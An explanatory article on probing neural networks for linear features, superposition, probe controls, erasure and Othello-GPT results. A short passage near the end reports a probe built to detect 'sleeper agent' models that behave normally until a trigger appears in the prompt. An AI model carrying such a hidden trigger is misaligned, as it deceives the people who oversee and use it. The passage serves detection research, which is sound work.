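# Probing neural networks for human-readable features, and why those features are spread across many dimensions

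## Activations, features and what it means for a feature to be spread out

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. A researcher feeds the network many inputs, records the numbers that one layer produces for each, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone, such as whether a text is in French, whether a film review is favourable, or what stands on a given square of a game board. Probes find many such properties, but each is usually represented by a pattern across many of the recorded numbers rather than by a single number, so labelling the network's parts one by one is not enough to understand it. Researchers have proposed several causes for this spreading. They have tried to remedy it both by building tools that separate the mixed properties in a trained network's activity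 and by training networks from the start to keep properties separate.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, fold the chain up to a chosen layer into a single function, which takes a text and returns *d* numbers. That list is the layer's activation vector for the text, or its hidden representation. A toy layer with *d* = 4 might return

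(3, 1, 3, 1)

for the French sentence "Le chien dort" (the dog is sleeping). Layers in real language models return thousands of numbers, but four are enough to show most of what follows.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token. Each vector passes through a series of blocks, and every block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. One part of each block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, forms weighted sums of the stream's coordinates and passes each sum separately through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer then adds weighted sums of the results to the stream. In an example from *Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a set of slides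 from Stanford (Işık, 2026), one coordinate inside the MLP layer is active for "Michael", another for "Jordan", and a third for the full name, and together they add "plays basketball" to the stream.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on which much later research builds, reserves "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for example by applying an activation function to each number separately. Such coordinates form a privileged basis. A basis is a set of directions from which you can build every possible vector in exactly one way. The coordinate axes are one basis for the toy layer, and any four perpendicular directions are another.

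### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise and that the network may represent. Garg and colleagues treat it as a function from texts to numbers whose value depends only on the text, so "is in French" has a value whether or not any network represents it. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's coordinates and can be pictured as an arrow. Suppose the toy layer stores "is in French" along (½, ½, ½, ½) and "mentions a dog" along (½, −½, ½, −½). We read a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation vector, here (3, 1, 3, 1), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This gives (3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/2 = 4 for French and (3 − 1 + 3 − 1)/2 = 2 for the dog feature. Adding four times the French direction to twice the dog direction gives back (3, 1, 3, 1).

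No single neuron is enough to determine either number. The first neuron's value of 3 could also come from a very French text (a value of 6 for French) that doesn't mention a dog.

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to real networks. For an input *x*, with activation vector *h(x)*,

*h(x)* ≈ *f₁(x)*·*w₁* + *f₂(x)*·*w₂* + … + *fₘ(x)*·*wₘ*

where *fᵢ(x)* is the value of feature *i* and *wᵢ* is its direction. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The step from the text to the features can be as complicated as the network allows, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to be nonlinear in almost every case. Their argument for linear storage is partly one of convenience. As *Toy Models of Superposition* points out, a typical layer begins with weighted sums, so the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

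When feature directions are not perpendicular, a reading of one feature can pick up others. If the toy layer also stores "is a question" along (½, ½, ½, −½), turning the sentence into a question of strength 2 changes the vector to (4, 2, 4, 0). The French reading rises from 4 to 5, although the text is no more French than before. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, splits every such reading into a signal and cross-talk, or interference, from the other features. A probe can sometimes correct for this interference. Here, reading along (½, 0, ½, 1) gives 4 again, because that direction is perpendicular to both the dog and the question directions. Garg and colleagues therefore give each feature two vectors, one along which the network stores it and one along which a probe reads it. These can differ, so a probe's weights do not reliably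 show where the network stores the feature.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks store some or many of their features as directions, from the strong form, that they store all or nearly all of them that way. Smith thought the weak form had considerable evidence but the strong form was speculative. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have called the strong form wrong. Under either form, a direction may not mean anything to a person. For example, a network might use one for something like the counter in a program's loop, which matches nothing in the input or the output.

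*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several published counterexamples to the strong form. In some language models the days of the week lie on a circle, and a recurrent network, an older design, stored each token's position in concentric shells. The weak form is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are linear, so any feature that fails the test can be excluded. Lee and colleagues therefore propose limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of data, with a stated tolerance for error. They also want researchers to say whether they mean that a linear probe can read the feature or that the network uses it, since a probe can read a feature that the network doesn't use. These are sensible precautions given how quickly the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has spread.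 By their count, it appeared in two new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

"Linear" can mean that each feature occupies a single line, or that features add together and scale, so that doubling a feature's value doubles the length of its arrow. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on which meaning applies in the linear representation hypothesis. It also reports signs of features that fit only the first meaning. In these cases, a line encodes a coordinate or a trigonometric value, but adding and scaling don't work as the second meaning requires.

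### Local and distributed codes

The distinction between representing a feature with one neuron and with a pattern over many neurons is much older than transformers. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) called a scheme local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed scheme, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) gives the example of computer text, where eight bits encode each letter and must be read together to identify it. A neuron is now called monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as cats and the fronts of cars.

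Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easier to think about and name, but argued that distributed codes generalise better and use units more efficiently. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, whatever the network learns about chimpanzees and onions carries over to gorillas without extra machinery. To see the gain in efficiency, suppose *n* on-off units must record where a dot lies, and each unit switches on when the dot falls inside its own circular zone. Larger zones locate the dot more precisely, because the pattern changes each time the dot crosses a zone boundary and larger zones put more boundaries in its path. For a feature with *k* continuous parameters, accuracy grows in proportion to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), where *r* is the radius. With six parameters, doubling the radius improves accuracy 32-fold. The scheme works only while few features are present at once,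 because when dots crowd the space, many different arrangements produce the same pattern.

The chapter appeared in a two-volume collection by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky also contributed a chapter, on how to interpret such models neurally and conceptually. Two years later, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky argued that the variables in a network have finer-grained meanings than the concepts people consciously use. He also noted that training provides target values only for the outputs, not for the hidden units in between. This procedure therefore doesn't assign any hidden unit to a named concept.

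### Four arrangements that look alike from a single neuron

There are several possible reasons why one feature can involve many neurons, or one neuron many features. In the informal note *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argued that the word "distributed" conflates two strategies, composition and superposition, and set aside a third case, rotation, as trivial. Features that need more than one dimension are a fourth case.

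In the rotated case, the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The French and dog directions in the toy layer are like this. They resemble two arrows drawn at right angles on a square sheet of paper, each pointing toward a corner, with the sheet's two edge directions standing for neurons. Each arrow has a component along both edge directions, but rotating the pair by an eighth of a turn would line up each arrow with just one.

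Superposition means that feature directions overlap, as some must when there are more features than dimensions. For example, if five arrows fan out from one point on a sheet of paper, no rotation can line up all five with two edges of the sheet.

Composition means that a feature that looks single is a sum of simpler ones. For example, if a panel has three lamps for colours and three for shapes, a red triangle lights two lamps. Its representation is spread out, though each lamp has a single meaning.

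A single feature may also need several dimensions. For example, the days of the week can be arranged as seven points around a circle, and it takes two coordinates to identify each point.

The coloured shapes, which Olah borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, show how many neurons each arrangement needs. Three colours and three shapes make nine objects. A local code needs nine neurons to represent them, a compositional code needs six, and a dense code, which gives every object an arbitrary on-off pattern, needs only four. With the dense code, however, a linear probe cannot pick out most colours or shapes. A probe can also succeed when the code is not compositional. In the local code, a probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the three neurons for red objects, yet Olah would not say that this code has a red feature.

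All of these except a strictly local code can produce polysemantic neurons or patterns that span many neurons, and a real layer may combine several of them. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* therefore treats polysemantic neurons as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis about their cause.

### What the arrangement changes for reading and editing

Without some assumption about how a distributed layer encodes features, a researcher has too many subsets of neurons to search. Any subset might jointly encode something, as Reing and colleagues stress, and the number of subsets doubles with every neuron added. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the researcher can look for a direction instead, which is much easier. How the researcher can use that direction depends on which arrangement holds.

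Suppose someone wants to make the toy layer's activations, (3, 1, 3, 1), less French. Switching off the first neuron gives (0, 1, 3, 1), which lowers the French reading from 4 to 2.5 but also lowers the dog reading from 2 to 0.5. Subtracting twice the French direction instead gives (2, 0, 2, 0), which lowers the French reading to 2 and leaves the dog reading at 2. The dog reading doesn't change because the two directions are perpendicular. When directions overlap, even subtracting the right one has side effects. For example, each unit of French removed also lowers the reading along the question direction by half a unit.

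According to the essay on polysemanticity, research on disentangled representations, in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor of the data, nearly always assumes fewer factors than dimensions. A method that makes this assumption may undo a rotation well but not help with superposition. Composition can also mislead anyone cataloguing features. Smith worried that a tool with too many entries to fill would list nine coloured shapes where the network has three colours and three shapes, and so miss how the network builds the coloured shapes from them.

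If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, no single direction moves every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday, and adding either one to every input pushes most days off the circle. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a practical version of this problem with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. On 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality, steering worked more reliably where the individual training examples gave similar directions, and where examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concluded that steering fails where one direction is a poor approximation to the model's representation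 of the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, but changing the training prompts did not remove the differences between behaviours. Seven types of prompt gave seven distinct directions, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others.

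## How a probe works and what its accuracy shows

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of several image classifiers to predict the same classes as the network. They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one place without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. Training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement was a by-product. The method works just as well with labels the network was never trained to predict, and most researchers now use it that way.

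### Fitting a probe by hand

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents the feature "is in French". The researcher collects French and non-French texts, labels them 1 or 0, runs them through the network and saves the layer's activation vector for each. The network is frozen, so its weights don't change. The researcher fits the probe on most of the labelled vectors and tests it on the rest. The test accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of the test texts are French, a probe that always predicts "French" is 90% accurate.

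The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It computes a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b* from the activation vector *h*, and turns the score into a probability that the text is French:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Fitting means choosing the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimise the total of −log *p* over the French texts and −log(1 − *p*) over the others. This problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

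The difference-of-means probe calculates its direction directly, as the average vector for French texts minus the average vector for the others, *w* = *μ₁* − *μ₀*. Its threshold is usually the score of the point halfway between the two averages. It can work with very few examples, but it misses any feature that leaves the average unchanged, such as one that makes a neuron's activation either unusually high or unusually low.

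Take a layer with two neurons that stores a text's length along (1, 1) and "is in French" along (1, −1), so that

*h* = (0, −1) + length × (1, 1) + French × (1, −1)

The researcher doesn't know this formula and has only the first four texts below for fitting.

| Text | Sentences | Activation vector | Score along (3, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
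| English | 3 | (3, 2) | 11 | 1 |
| French | 3 | (4, 1) | 13 | 3 |
| French | 5 | (6, 3) | 21 | 3 |
| French, held out | 2 | (3, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| English, held out | 4 | (4, 3) | 15 | 1 |

The French average is (5, 2) and the English average is (2, 1), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 1). The halfway point, (3.5, 1.5), scores 12. With 12 as the threshold, the probe classifies all four training texts correctly but both held-out texts incorrectly. The French training texts happened to be longer, so the probe's direction is partly a length direction.

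Logistic regression does better here. With *w* = (2, −2) and *b* = −4, it gives every French text in the table a probability of 0.88 and every English text 0.12. Larger weights along the same direction would push these probabilities closer to 1 and 0, so researchers usually penalize large weights.

### Six claims that a score might support

A researcher who reports 95% accuracy may want to conclude that the layer contains the feature, that the probe has found its direction, or that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim, which for the French feature come to this:

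1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts "is in French" better than a guess that ignores the activations.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, recovers the feature to within a stated error.
3. **Identification.** The researcher has recovered the direction along which the network stores the feature.
4. **Functional substitution.** The model behaves as before when a reconstruction built from the recovered features replaces its activations.
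5. **Causal deployment.** Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, and does so through the claimed pathway.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The account correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it.

A successful probe supports a claim at level 1 or 2. The difference-of-means probe in the example predicts its training labels perfectly but still gets the direction wrong, so it does not support a claim at level 3. A level does not always imply the ones before it. For example, a reconstruction may preserve a model's behaviour but produce it by a different computation.

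Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish features whose presence a threshold can detect from features whose reading stays within a small error *ε* of 0 or 1 on every input. A probe can be 100% accurate even when only a tiny gap separates its readings for inputs with the feature from those without it, and a further layer may then be unable to combine the feature with others. A low score doesn't show that a feature is absent, since some overlapping features need a nonlinear decoder.

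### Labels that go along with something else

In the example, comparing texts of the same length solves the length problem. The table contains one English and one French text of three sentences each, and the difference between their vectors is (4, 1) − (3, 2) = (1, −1), which is the French direction. Good negative examples match the positive ones in everything except the feature. For a French probe, that means texts of the same length and on the same subjects, probably including some in Spanish and Italian, so that the probe can't get the answer right from accented letters and Latin roots alone.

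Testing a probe on a random held-out part of the data does not catch this kind of error, because that part has the same correlations. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, gives the example of a probe for the position of a target object. If the target was a red mug throughout training, the probe may have learned to locate the red mug rather than the target. The paper therefore uses the term "weak decodability" for a probe's success on data like its training data. Strong decodability requires the same probe to work, without refitting, on inputs that the researcher has deliberately changed.

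Matching examples is harder when two features nearly always occur together. Many words belong almost exclusively to one part of speech, so a probe for nouns might rely entirely on the identity of the word. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation vector from a list of features instead of predicting features from activations. They remove one set of features at a time, refit the probe, and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. If removing the part-of-speech labels while keeping the word identities makes no difference, the labels explain nothing beyond what the word identities already explain.

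In the two-neuron example, an encoding probe given only labels for which texts are French assigns the French feature the direction (3, 1), the same as the difference of means. When it is also given the texts' lengths, it assigns (1, −1). The correction works only for features the researcher thought to include.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model from 2018, and to versions of the speech model wav2vec2. In the basic speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Removing the phonetic features still hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker labels, so higher probe accuracy did not mean a larger contribution to the reconstruction. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, a probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features contributed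 almost nothing to reconstructing those layers. They also found that grammatical features explained some variation beyond what word meanings explained, in both text and speech models. This is good evidence against the worry that probes for grammar detect only words. The rankings of feature sets are less secure, because each set's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it.

### When the probe does the work

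A flexible enough probe can learn a labelling that has nothing to do with how the network organises its activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might get the tag for past-tense verbs and keep it in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

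On the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but had a far greater capacity to memorise. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 on part of speech and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

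Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it there. On an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers, the probe was nearly as accurate (96.3%) as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

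A control task is useful only if it contains the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

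*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind control tasks. A probe built from prompts scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that this probe contributed little of its own. Random tags are still determined by the word, and the activations usually encode which word it is. Success on the control task may therefore come partly from the representation, so low selectivity is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself.

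Description-length probing measures a probe's accuracy and complexity on one scale, in bits. Voita and Titov proposed it in 2020, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, recommends it for weighing accuracy against complexity. For example, someone might send the language labels for 1,000 texts, half of them French, to a recipient who already has the activation vectors. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits, one for each label. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to about 152 bits, but the message must also describe the probe. The activations clearly help if that description takes 100 bits, for a total of 252, but not if it takes 900, which brings the total to 1,052. A feature counts as more strongly encoded when the whole message is shorter.

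### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation *R* contains about a property *T*, they argued, the right quantity is the mutual information:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

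Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal probe reads the activations. A real probe's average loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. It also follows that there is no difference between reading the property from the representation and learning the task.

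Their next argument undermines probing itself. Processing can't add information, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the input sentence. They also contain no less if different sentences always produce different vectors, which is almost certain. By this measure, every layer that keeps sentences distinct is as good as the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues estimated these quantities in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT's vectors beat a control based only on the word, not its context, in just five of them.

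The argument is valid, but a probe measures how easily a reader of limited power can extract a feature, which is what most people who use probes want to know. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would quickly alert a person to the lion. Pimentel and colleagues themselves called for a formal definition of ease of extraction, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) supplies one by measuring what a reader with particular starting beliefs can learn from a limited amount of data. By that measure, processing can increase the available information.

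Linear probes are also justified because they match what the network's next layer can read in a single step. No nonlinear probe is an equally natural choice. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes researchers as divided over whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available.

### Features that random networks make readable

A linear probe can easily extract a feature even if training didn't put it there. Hänni and colleagues proved this for a layer with random weights and ReLU activations, whose inputs are many yes-or-no features with only a few on at once. If the layer is wide enough, a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of inputs, that is, whether both are on.

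An example with a few neurons shows why. Each neuron has a weight of +1 or −1 from each of two features, A and B, so there are four possible neurons. The one with two negative weights always outputs zero. The other three behave as follows.

| A | B | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | Half of (first − second − third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
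| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the neurons, and it equals A AND B. In a wide random layer, each of the four combinations of signs for any given pair of features occurs in about a quarter of the neurons. The probe for that pair gives a positive weight to neurons where the signs agree and a negative weight to those where they differ. Other active features add noise, but it averages out over the neurons, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the layer's width. With 1,000 input features, probes for all 499,500 pairs can use the same layer.

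Nothing in such a network uses any of these ANDs, so a probe that detects "is in French and mentions a dog" may be responding to a combination that the layer produces by accident. In the small example, adding the second and third neurons gives the exclusive-or of A and B (one or the other but not both). Hänni and colleagues suggest that such accidents explain why Marks (2024) could probe language models for the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features.

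The theorem applies to very wide layers, and its proof builds each probe from known weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted to a modest number of examples would succeed. But random layers also help probes in practice. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Probing the same architecture with random weights is therefore an obvious baseline, and it matters most for features that are combinations of simpler ones.

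### Erasing and editing what a probe finds

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasure. They fitted a linear probe, removed its direction *w* from every activation vector, and repeated the procedure with new probes until none could beat guessing the commonest label. For a yes-or-no feature, each removal replaces *h* with

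*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

In the two-neuron example, removing the direction (1, −1) turns both the French vector (4, 1) and the English vector (3, 2) into (2.5, 2.5). But the five-sentence French text still has larger values than the one-sentence English text, so a second probe could do better than chance by using length, and another round of removal would erase length too. To check for this problem, Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model. If its performance recovered, the loss of the erased property was enough to explain the damage. As a second control, they removed the same number of random directions.

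They tested BERT on predicting words, which it did with about 94% accuracy before any erasure.

| Erased feature | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
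| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across six features, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the feature's importance to BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden.

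Harmless erasure is weaker evidence than harmful erasure because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a second copy of the information or another route to the same answer. They describe a complementary test, activation patching, in which the researcher takes the part of one input's activation that lies along the probe's direction and inserts it while the model processes another input. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses something along that direction. Either test can provide evidence for level 5 on Shi and colleagues' scale, but showing that the effect runs through the claimed pathway takes further work.

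A probe's direction can also mix components that the model uses with components that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It ranks these directions by the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly each one affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing directions that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers much more often than removing the same number at random. Removing directions that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

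Being able to read a feature is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to catch "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted the probe on short exchanges in which the user asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous and the assistant answered yes or no. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the resulting direction separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the large distance between the activations for the two kinds of prompt, which many directions would have separated. The probe was excellent at detecting triggered prompts in those models, but its success is little evidence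 that its direction represents danger.

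## What probes have found in vision, language and game-playing networks

Researchers have fitted probes to networks that classify photographs, write text, play board games and predict video, and have found readable properties in all of them.

### Image classes, layer by layer

When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for image classes, most of the improvement with depth came in the later blocks. The linear probes' error was still 76% after seven of the 16 blocks and fell to 31% over the last nine. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%, where the network halves the height and width of its image grid and doubles the number of channels (the separate maps it computes).

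Part of this trend could come from the probes having more inputs at later layers. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel to keep the probes small, so a probe had 256 inputs after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But extra inputs can't explain why the error fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each. They did not edit the activations to test whether the network uses the information the probes found. This hardly matters for the last layer, because the network's own output step is a linear classifier that takes that layer as input.

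### Word forms and grammar

Much of the early probing work on language models used BERT and GPT-2. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) extended it to 25 models, including Llama-3.1 8B, and to six languages. They probed for a word's lexeme ("walk" for both "walks" and "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. At each layer they fitted a linear probe and a probe with one small hidden layer.

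Linear probes recovered inflection at every depth, scoring roughly 0.9 to 1.0 in English and 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish, the hardest of the six languages. Lexemes were easy to recover in early layers and harder in later ones, with accuracy in Turkish falling from 0.95 to 0.25. Selectivity, the margin over a control task with random labels, was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but near zero for lexemes. The low selectivity for lexemes is less of a problem than it looks, because a lexeme is nearly a label for the word form, so a layer that encodes word identity well makes both the real and the random task easy. The drop in lexeme accuracy with depth is also hard to interpret, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and, as Li and Subramani note, rare words account for most of the errors.

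They also tried to shift "jumped" toward "jumping" by adding the average "-ing" vector minus the average "-ed" vector to the word's activations. This usually worked, but they measured success with their own linear probe rather than the model's next-word predictions. Moving activations from one class average toward another will nearly always change the output of a probe that separates the two classes, so the test is weak evidence that the model uses the direction.

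Grammaticality is a more abstract property, and it is hard to isolate because ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used difference-of-means probes on the final hidden layer of 25 models. They fitted each probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs, with each set targeting one rule, such as subject-verb agreement. A probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five points. The probe for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, succeeded on 13.4% of the sets, and the probe for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B succeeded on 94.0%.

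Success is a low bar here. In five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged about 67%, where guessing gives 50%. The controls are thorough, though:

- **Position.** Probes fitted just before the point where the two sentences of a pair diverge in grammaticality found nothing beyond noise.
- **Probability.** Li and Kim refitted the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 points.
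- **Plausibility.** Probes fitted on sensible sentences lost only about one point on nonsensical ones.
- **Other rules.** Probes fitted on one rule often worked on others, and excluding tests on the same rule lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average at the end of the sentence.

English probes also worked on other languages in the Llama models, but much less well in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. Li and Kim did not test whether the models use this direction when generating text. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between their probes' scores and sentence probability. He, Chen and colleagues earlier decoded grammaticality layer by layer in *Decoding Probing* and found abstract grammatical structure in intermediate layers.

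### Othello and the wrong labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only a list of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

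Li and colleagues then fitted probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

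They tested this by adjusting the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed for one square, then comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. They worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

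Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of for its colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. When probing for colour, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

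Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If black is +1 and white is −1, the disc's colour is *m* × *t*.

| To move | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | Colour | ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) | +1 |
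| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) | −1 |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) | −1 |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) | +1 |

Suppose a layer stores *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *k*, and to classify colour, this score must be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. But the scores in the first and last rows add up to 2*k*, and so do the scores in the middle two, so no choice of weights works. A probe with just two hidden units can compute colour exactly, as the last column shows. The nonlinear probes presumably did something like this.

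The relative labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the task, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn and can apply the same legal-move rule to both.

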